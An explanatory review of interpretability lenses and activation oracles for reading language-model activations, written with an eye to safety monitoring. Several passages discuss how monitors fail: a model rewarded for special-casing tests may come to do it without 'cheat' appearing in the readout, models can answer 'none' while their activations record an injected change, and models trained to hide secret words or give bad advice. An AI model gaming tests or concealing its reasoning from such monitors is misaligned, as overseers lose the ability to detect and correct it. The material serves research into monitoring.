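Averaging over prompts separates a word from the uses a particular prompt makes of it. Suppose a nudge pushes an activation slightly towards "spider". This raises the score of "eight" in a passage about legs and the score of "flies" in a passage about diet. In almost any passage, it makes the model a little more likely to write "spider" at some point. As an invented example, suppose the nudge adds 3 to the score of "eight" in one passage out of 100 and nothing in the rest, and adds 0.2 to the score of "spider" in all of them. The averages are 0.03 for "eight" and 0.2 for "spider", whereas the Jacobian of the leg passage alone would put "eight" far ahead. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear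 Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes a separate matrix for each input, which reproduces the model's output on that input almost exactly but gives little information about what an activation means on other inputs.

Measuring effects on later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" when it reaches "Jordan", although "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A lens that measures effects only on the current position therefore has little to connect the activation with "basketball". In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

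The procedure for building the lens is short:

1. Run the model on a passage and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one of the numbers in the final residual stream, add up its values at all positions, and run a backward pass. This gives the derivative of the sum with respect to every stored activation. Only targets at or after each source position contribute.
3. Average these derivatives over source positions. The result is one row of the passage's matrix for each layer.
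4. Repeat for the other numbers in the final stream, then average the matrices over all passages.

Step 2 sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. Summing gives more weight to early source positions because more text follows them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which adapts the lens to Mamba, a different architecture, defines it with the sum. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the penultimate layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

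Their standard lens uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from text that resembles training data. For a model with 5,000 numbers in its residual stream, building this lens would take 5 million backward passes, though many of them can run together. But a lens built from only 10 passages recovered intermediate results better than the logit and tuned lenses, and the other 990 brought modest gains. Nanda reports that building one from four passages for an open model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end processors. Once the matrices exist, a readout takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

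### Which lens recovers a known intermediate

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate that neither appears in the prompt nor is the predicted next token. The sets cover two-step facts, prompts in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and short passages that evoke an idea without naming it. For each prompt, they chose one token position and checked whether the intermediate was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They repeated this for a range of k values and combined the results into one score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the intermediate first.

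The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and evoked ideas, and large for the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing from the couplets or the evoked ideas. The difference is illustrated by a two-step prompt that requires the colour of Mars without naming the planet. Layer numbers in this study are percentages of the network's depth.

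| Lens | Source of the correction | Top tokens, from lower to higher layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned | Training to match the final output | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| Jacobian | Average measured effect on outputs | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

On the same models, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, and the J-lens was the worst through most of the network. The two results are consistent because the tuned lens learns to infer from early signals what kind of token the answer will be, then returns the most likely token of that kind at every layer. "Mars" appears lower in its list. Nanda explains the difference by what each method estimates. A trained map estimates what the final layer will contain when the current layer contains "Mars", including everything the model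 usually computes from Mars in between. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation holds now.

Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix A_ℓ is almost the identity, and removing the constant b_ℓ makes its readouts nearly the same as the logit lens's. Its better predictions in those layers therefore come from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

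These scores count a hit at any layer, so a monitor that reads one fixed layer should score lower. The prompts also use only intermediates that fit in a single token. Both choices apply equally to all three lenses, so the ranking should be more reliable than the scores. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens "a very useful tool", because it recovers much of the same content in later layers and requires no preparation.

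### The J-space and how much it holds

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token in the vocabulary. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation, so the vector can serve as a ready-made probe for that token.

A vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so J-lens vectors can typically add up to any activation, and in many different ways. Saying that an activation is a combination of them would rule nothing out. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors can produce with non-negative weights:

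h_J = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

Gradient pursuit searches for the part of an activation that lies in the J-space by adding vectors one by one to bring their sum closer to the activation. The resulting sparse decomposition is usually less repetitive than the ranked list. For example, "spider" and "spiders" probably have similar vectors, so both would rank high, but once the sum includes one, adding the other brings it little closer to the activation.

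The researchers measured capacity by adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a vector from a random set of the same size would. In the middle layers, the median was about 25 vectors. Together, these explained at most 10% of the variation in the activation beyond what random vectors explained. The rest includes much of what the model needs to process text, such as syntax and formatting, and a J-lens readout omits most of it.

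Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the top 25 tokens at any given comma included about six of the words read so far across all the middle layers combined, but only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole 80-word category appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. The readout seems to represent the category through its members. A word that a monitor sees in the readout may therefore never have occurred in the text, and may appear only because the model is processing something related.

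### Which layers have readable content

Readouts from Sonnet 4.5 carry meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth, or roughly layers 30 to 74 of an 80-layer model. In earlier layers, they are hardly more concentrated on particular tokens than noise. Within this range, the same word tends to stay at the top across neighbouring positions, as expected if it reflects an idea that lasts longer than one token. In later layers, the lens increasingly returns the next token.

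When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the result of each step appeared in the order of the calculation. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the list at around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

The lens finds no meaningful words in the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to read what they contain. An experiment without the lens suggests that something does change near layer 38. The researchers replaced the input for a country's name with a mixture of two countries. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture, but from about layer 38 it settled close to the activation for one country or the other.

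The lack of readable words in early layers is at least partly a fault of the J-lens. In *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that errors build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. Their R-lens changes only the backward pass, so the model's outputs stay the same. It treats the rescaling factor in each normalization as a constant, simplifies the derivative of the nonlinear function in the feed-forward networks, and splits the gradient evenly where two branches multiply each other.

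On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens recovered "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not until layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never recovered it at that position. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size, and the smallest models tested showed none.

Blank and colleagues conclude that the early layers contain verbalizable content, and the examples support this. Some of the early readouts are simple associations, such as "fifth" after "fourth", so they may play a different role from those in the middle layers. Most of the concepts reappear in later layers, where the J-lens finds them, so the R-lens is more useful for tracing when a model computes something than for detecting that it did.

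### Replications on open models

Nanda and his students Blank and Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from 25 passages. It recovered the intermediates for prompts in other languages and for misspellings. The scores for evoked ideas looked poor, but Nanda counts that test as a success because the scoring accepted only one word as correct and related words ranked high. The layers divided into bands less cleanly than in Claude. The results for couplets and arithmetic did not replicate, which may be due to mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model.

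Other researchers have since used the lens on a range of open models. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* can inspect Qwen's readouts on the spider question. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) prompted models to think of a sport without naming it. One model wrote about the thud of a boot against a sphere. At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001.

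*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The main test was how high each lens ranked the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at this. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens one to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because later tokens are supposed to be its strength. But the post did not test how well the lenses recover unstated intermediates, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

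The post also warns that a lens can score well on next-token rank while ignoring the activation, because common tokens are often right. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ seemed to make the J-lens win in 7 of 11 layers. Across 60 prompts, however, this version ranked only nine different tokens first, all fillers such as commas.

Another improvement reduces noise in the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of the Jacobian carries most of its strength. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), Yan and colleagues' improved lens keeps only the pairs of source and target positions with the largest effects. They report that it recovers correct intermediates significantly more often.

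### What a list of tokens leaves out

The J-lens can return only single tokens, so it returned "black" for blackmail and "phot" for photosynthesis, and a reader has to guess the rest. A plan whose central idea has no single-token name might not show up clearly in the output.

A list also doesn't show how its words relate. If a readout contains "user", "deceive" and "hidden", the model may be planning to deceive the user, or it may suspect that the user is deceiving it. A safety investigator would need to know which. At some positions, the top tokens make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues say this is unusual in the middle layers, but they have not measured how often it happens or established whether the cause is noise, missing words or content that people fail to recognize.

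The volume of output is also a practical problem. The top ten tokens at each of 43 middle layers and 10,000 positions come to 4.3 million words for a single coding task. Nanda suggests passing the lists to a language model and asking it what stands out. A monitor could instead track the scores of a few chosen words such as "fake", which takes much less compute, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for, as with any probe.

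### Concepts longer than one token

Gurnee and colleagues' first remedy, the template lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's activations at the ends of these passages to get μ_w, subtract the average μ over all words, and correct for the directions in which activations vary most anyway:

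t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result is a direction that distinguishes moments when the model is about to say w from other moments. The calculation is the same for "photosynthesis" as for "spider". On 126 two-step prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, the template lens performed about equally well at every length, while the J-lens got much worse as the intermediates got longer.

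The template lens, however, involves no causal measurement, and like the tuned lens it sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate steps. A few words also appear near the top of its lists almost regardless of the text, and adding each new word requires a few hundred runs of the model. A second variant, the oracle lens, produces free phrases but needs two additional trained models.

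Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid a fixed list. Their Concept Lens takes promising first tokens from the J-lens or R-lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them given the original prompt, which yields candidates such as "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a fixed, unrelated text, records the activations that follow, and scores how well their direction agrees with the activation under study. The score does not depend on how likely the model was to propose the candidate. This matters because the model could guess a fitting phrase from the prompt alone. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation with one from a paired prompt, the ranking moved towards the other prompt's concept.

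They tested the method on 2,400 prompts and five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct concept in the top ten, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 36.6% |
| Template lens | 21.7% |

Most failures occur because the right phrase is not among the candidates to be scored. When the researchers added it by hand, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. The template lens reached 68% to 81% under the same conditions. Its low score in the table is mainly due to its candidate list, which contained only about a quarter of the target concepts even after Gong and colleagues tripled the list's size.

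Whole phrases can also express some relations that single tokens miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and to a version whose statements contradicted each other. The readout favoured "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one.

Preparing Concept Lens for a new model takes about 0.1 processor-hours if a J-lens or R-lens already exists, compared with 20 to 30 processor-hours and at least $1,500 in API fees for the template lens. Most of its computation happens later, because it builds new candidates for each readout. Reading the 52 layers it covers in Qwen 3.6 27B takes about 4 seconds at one position. At that rate, reading every position of a 10,000-token coding task one after another would take about 11 hours, so a monitor could practically use it only at a few positions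 that a faster method had already picked out.

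## Testing whether the model uses the words that are read out

When a model processes the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the Jacobian lens returns "spider" at intermediate layers. "Spider" can be decoded from the activations, but the model might still reach "eight" without using it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" and checked whether the number of legs in the answer changed.

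### Swapping two words inside an activation

Call the J-lens vector for "spider" v_s and the one for "ant" v_t, and let V be the matrix with these two columns. The swap takes three steps:

1. Compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together fit the activation h most closely.
2. Exchange the two numbers, which gives σ(c).
3. Write the result back: h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c).

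Suppose an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". The swap subtracts 4v_s and adds 4v_t. The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same, and it should include most of the information about grammar and the question being asked. The pseudoinverse is needed because the vectors for two animals probably overlap. If both had length 1 and their inner product were 0.5, plain inner products would give 5.5 for "spider" and 3.5 for "ant" instead of 5 and 1.

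The researchers made this swap at every token position, and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Unlike activation patching, the swap needs no second prompt, because the vector for "ant" comes from unrelated text. The researchers also didn't search for a direction that would change the leg count, which lowers the risk of the illusion that such searches can produce.

Swaps also worked on less factual intermediates. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered "big" in Chinese, while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to "long" in Chinese. In another test, the model was told whether its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, then asked to choose A or B. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two sets of words reversed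 the choice in both cases. A swap can also change a planned rhyme and the words leading up to it.

### How often the answer follows

Gurnee and colleagues ran the swap on 50 two-step factual prompts, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. A trial counted as a success only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fits the replacement. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

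Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors succeeded substantially less often than J-lens swaps on all three models. Removing the intermediate's J-lens direction also changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Besides producing more readable lists, the J-lens therefore has vectors that are closer to the directions the model computes with.

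The vector for "spider" might contain some of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. If the spider swap relied on the "8" in its vector, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 percent.

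Nanda considers a subtler alternative, using the example of the capital of the country that makes champagne. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. The model could then get something generally French from "champagne" and the capital direction from the wording, and add the two without identifying the country as a separate step. Nanda thinks the difference in layers makes this unlikely for Claude. But when Nanda's team repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. That may be right, but until someone tests harder facts, the evidence for a separate first step is much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

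### One swap, sixteen questions

If the model has a general representation of France, one swap should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. They then tested four questions in each of four categories, with twelve swaps per question. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the amounts that the swap subtracts and adds raised this to 101.

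Success rates varied widely between categories, which the average doesn't show. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never did. The success rate for months was between these two. Swaps between animals rarely worked, so the spider example is unusually favourable. After a failed swap, the model usually kept its original answer, although the expected answer often appeared lower in the ranking.

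Swaps mostly failed when the original word appeared only weakly in the lens before the swap. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the vectors for the number words. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations, so a failed swap is poor evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

Doubling the strength can also produce values outside the J-space, which allows only non-negative amounts. In the example with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it would leave −3 units of "spider". The extra 25 successes may therefore partly come from putting the model in a state it would not reach by itself.

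### How much the rest of the activation contributes

These swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the answer, but other directions might carry the same concept and work just as well. To test this, the researchers built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. For each intermediate, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split each vector into a J-space part, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the variance.

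| What the swap exchanged, over 90 two-step prompts | Answer followed the replacement |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the intermediate's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. The fall from 28% to 6% supports this, but holding the coordinates fixed keeps the old concept in the J-space at full strength as well as stopping the new one from entering. Some of the fall could come from the old concept outweighing a direct effect of the remainder. Deleting the old concept from the J-space, instead of preserving it, would help separate the two explanations.

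The small J-space part still has far more influence than you would expect from its size. Therefore, if a method tries to reconstruct all of an activation's content, most of what it recovers may have little to do with how the model reached a particular answer.

### Following a calculation through the layers

On the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers. To check this order without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over many prompts in which the first result was 21, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at a single layer.

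Changing 21 in this way flipped the final answer at around layer 71 and had no effect much earlier or later. Changing 42 worked at around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. These are the depths at which the lens shows each number. The narrow ranges make sense if the model uses 21 once, to compute 42, because changing 21 after that would make no difference.

Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 then tested what the model does with each number:

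| Swap | Answer that became much more likely | Calculation it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 42 to 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 to 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Inserting 63 gives a different answer depending on which number it replaces. If the swap only pushed the model towards a fixed output, both swaps would have given the same answer, so the difference is strong causal evidence for an unwritten step.

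Part of the calculation is missing from the J-space, though. Swapping the original 17 or 4 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition elsewhere and put only the result in the J-space. Swapping the 7 had a partial effect. Someone reading the lens would see what the model had worked out by each stage, but not always how it got there.

### Information the model uses without the J-space

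In the next experiments, the researchers gave the model different tasks that rely on the same fact. In one, the model read a Spanish passage that never named the language, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
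| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, answers to questions like the first three followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, interprets this as two routes for the same fact, and the swap disrupts only one of them.

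In the other experiment, the readout didn't contain the information at all. Claude can continue a text whose lines all break at about the same width, which requires it to keep track of line length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". The same swap now changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The swap covered every token position, so it can't have failed to move the line break because it missed a count in the J-space elsewhere in the text.

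A separate test suggests that a probe can detect some of what the lens misses. Past-tense sentences shifted a tense probe's output by six standard deviations, even after the researchers had removed the J-space part of the probe, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed most of the J-space's content at once. At each token position, over a band of layers, they deleted the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared any word among the ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would not simply stop the model from giving its answer. The version that covered the most layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

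They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest version barely affected its performance on five: multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging grammar. On seven others, its performance fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia, two-step questions, translation and writing sonnets.

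The last two tasks used the same set of school mathematics problems. The ablation reduced accuracy much more when the model had to answer immediately than when it could write out its reasoning. To answer immediately, the model must carry a result such as 21 from layer to layer, where the ablation can delete it. The ablation can't delete a result written in the chain of thought, because the model can read it from the text in later forward passes.

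The researchers describe the tasks that hold up under the ablation as automatic and the ones that degrade as flexible. This distinction fits the passage and line-length experiments well, but it fits the fourteen tasks less neatly. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space, yet performance on trivia fell sharply. Some trivia questions may contain hidden steps. Or the ablation may do more damage to any task with a free-form answer, because it spares the words that are about to come next but not those the model will need a few tokens later. In all five robust tasks, the model has to choose, classify or copy.

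Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will use the J-space. If automatic processing is defined as whatever survives the ablation, as they suggest it could be, then the claim that it survives is true by definition, so a prediction made in advance is more informative. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists Anthropic invited to comment, proposed testing whether the J-space is needed to connect items across a delay. Anthropic adapted this to sequences in which the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river", with distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent.

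### What a monitor could miss

The Spanish passage shows that a monitor can read a word from the J-space even when the task at hand doesn't depend on it. If "deceive" appeared beside a suspicious action, that would be a reason to investigate, but only an intervention could establish that the word contributed to the action.

The line-length experiment shows the more dangerous mistake, because the model used information that never appeared in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic and bypasses the J-space in the same way. For example, a coding model rewarded thousands of times for special-casing tests might eventually do so without "cheat" or "fake" ever appearing in the lens. The model might not need written reasoning to do this either, so reading its chain of thought might not help.

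A clean readout is therefore stronger evidence against a new plan that the model has to work out than against a practised behaviour. The tense result suggests that a probe trained on known examples may work better for practised behaviour. An investigator could also ask the model about the behaviour and read the lens while the model processes the question, since asking about line length brought it into the J-space. But this would show only that the information was available, and the question would have changed what the model was doing.

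### Can the model report what researchers insert?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model can put J-space content into words. They told it that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" while it read the message, and asked what it had detected. In most trials it named the word. The injection did not make the model say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so it did more than raise the word's score everywhere. They also split other representations of a concept into a J-space part and a remainder, and injected each separately. The J-space part produced nearly as many correct reports as the word vectors did, while the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

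In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a stricter task with a single correct answer. They showed three open models ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the changed token or "none". The text was identical whether or not they added a vector. They scored only the first token of the answer, so a model could not use its own reply as a clue.

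| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random vectors of the same size did no better than the 10% expected from guessing among the ten positions, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. These rates probably overstate how well the models would do on an arbitrary concept, because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that worked best in calibration. The results also depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, LLaMA correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

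Zou and colleagues then used patching to identify two groups of attention heads. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, influences whether the model reports any position. One or two router heads in a later layer help determine which position it reports. When the researchers took the two groups' outputs from runs with injections at different positions, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' run. Restoring the gate heads' values from a run without an injection suppressed the report, even when the router heads carried the position.

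A model can therefore answer "none" while its activations contain the location of a change, which is a good reason not to treat its denial as a substitute for reading its activations. The task tests only whether a model can tell where something changed. Zou and colleagues cite critics who argue that such reports may reflect general anomaly detection, and reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if the report depends on that change. For monitoring, the error rate matters more than whether the reports count as introspection, and it is still high.

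### What outside experts accept and dispute

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* that many of the J-space results follow from how Anthropic built the lens. The method selects directions by their effect on output, so unsurprisingly, later layers use them. Hoel adds that the much simpler logit lens finds a lot of the same structure. In a commentary that Anthropic invited, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors also expect the lens to pick out directions with large effects.

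This objection is strong against the claim that J-lens vectors have unusually broad influence, but weaker against the swaps. The lens selects the "ant" vector because it makes the model more likely to say "ant". This doesn't guarantee that inserting the vector will produce "6", or that inserting 63 at two different stages will produce two different sums. The objection also doesn't explain why the Spanish passage continues in Spanish. Hoel mainly criticizes what the paper implies about consciousness, and he grants that reportable information may be useful for multi-step reasoning.

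Hoel also questions the division of the network into early, middle and late layers. An outside analysis of several open models did not find the sharp boundaries that Anthropic showed for Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the late boundary partly after the fact. The swaps can work without sharp boundaries, but the choice of layers still matters. One experiment used a sentence that implied France without naming it. Deleting "France" at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say the word. Deleting it at layers 38 to 54 left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. The same word can have different roles at different layers, and anyone who applies the method to a new model will have to find the relevant layers again.

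Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful, approximate access to it. He expects the approximation to cause more trouble in interventions than in reading, because a swap or deletion removes only part of a concept and also changes whatever else the imperfect vector contains. His team's replication on Qwen failed for couplets and arithmetic, but other swaps changed the answers to prompts in other languages and weakly affected what the model reported thinking of.

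The team also found that in Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Subtracting these tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognize puns and other wordplay. But deleting the vectors had little effect, and Nanda notes that it is hard to rule out that the subtraction simply disrupted the model.

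Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these form one connected system. Representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might have little influence on each other and affect the output through separate mechanisms. The lens would still find both, because both make certain words more likely. Anthropic did find attention heads that preferentially carry J-space content between positions, but the published scores are averages, so each head might handle only part of that content. If there is one system, success at reading a model's plans in coding tasks is some evidence that the same readout will work in a negotiation. If there are many, a monitor's builders would have to repeat the causal tests in each domain.

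## Training a language model to describe activations in sentences

Since 2024, researchers have been building verbalizers, language models that take activations as input and describe them in ordinary prose. A sentence can express relations and whole situations, unlike the list of words that a vocabulary lens produces. But a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything, whether or not the activation supports it.

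### From untrained readers to trained ones

The earliest of these methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert an activation into a second prompt and let the model itself decode it, with no training. For example, one could take the "webs" activation from the spider question, put it in place of a blank in a request to describe a word, and see whether the model writes about spiders. This takes little preparation, but Gong and colleagues cite a study in which familiar word associations overrode the information in the inserted activation. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced later in 2024, trains a model to do the decoding. The researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and store activations from its chat with a user. They then fine-tune a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant takes, using the instruction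 to determine the right answers.

### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to turn this narrow skill into a general one. Their activation oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained weights. Using it takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and store the residual stream at one layer, for one token or for many.
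2. Write a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, one placeholder token for each stored activation, and a question in plain English, such as whether the sentiment is positive.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each stored activation to the residual stream at its placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The third step rescales each stored activation v to the length of the activation h that is already at the placeholder:

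h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 400, the oracle receives v shrunk by a factor of 40. This norm-matching lets one oracle read activations from different layers, and the difference between two activations, without separate calibration. It also discards the length of v, so the oracle can use only the direction of v. Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to h because replacing h caused trouble in training. With replacement, the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold by the time they reached the insertion layer.

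The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the assistant's instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | A free-form answer, such as "Formal and professional" |
| Yes/no classification, from seven datasets | 336,000 | Whether a statement is true, a review positive, and so on |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The text just before or after the tokens whose activations it receives |

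The third task, context prediction, needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. The oracle has to predict text outside the stretch it receives, so it must use what the activations encode about the surrounding text. To test whether variety helps as well as volume, Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each. The oracle trained on a set with 60% context prediction did better on most measures than the one trained on only the first two tasks.

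### What the oracles recovered

The most informative tests require the oracle to report information that the text doesn't contain. In one, researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. In another, a model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt and concealed what the instruction said. In a third, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods, and the oracle saw only activations from a sentence giving the person's name. Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracles on the original models and never on fine-tuned ones.

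| Hidden information | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained reader |

The oracle still outputs the wrong secret word about four times out of five. A much cruder method, which starts the user's next message with "The secret is" and lets the model finish it, is also competitive. Oracles matched or beat such methods, which don't use the model's internals, on two of three secret-keeping tasks.

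The oracle may not be the only cause of the low score on invented people. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions, so their activations may not encode the facts robustly. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the full training mixture did no better than simpler ones on that model.

The most relevant test for safety work used models trained to give bad advice. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned six models on risky financial advice, dangerous sports or bad medical advice, mixed with ordinary chat. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on a harmless request for a joke, and gave the oracle the difference. A second model read the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models and guessed what the training had been about. Its guesses scored 2 out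 of 5 on average, about the same as with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A guess can score 2 by identifying the subject, such as finance, without noticing that the advice was harmful. Most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

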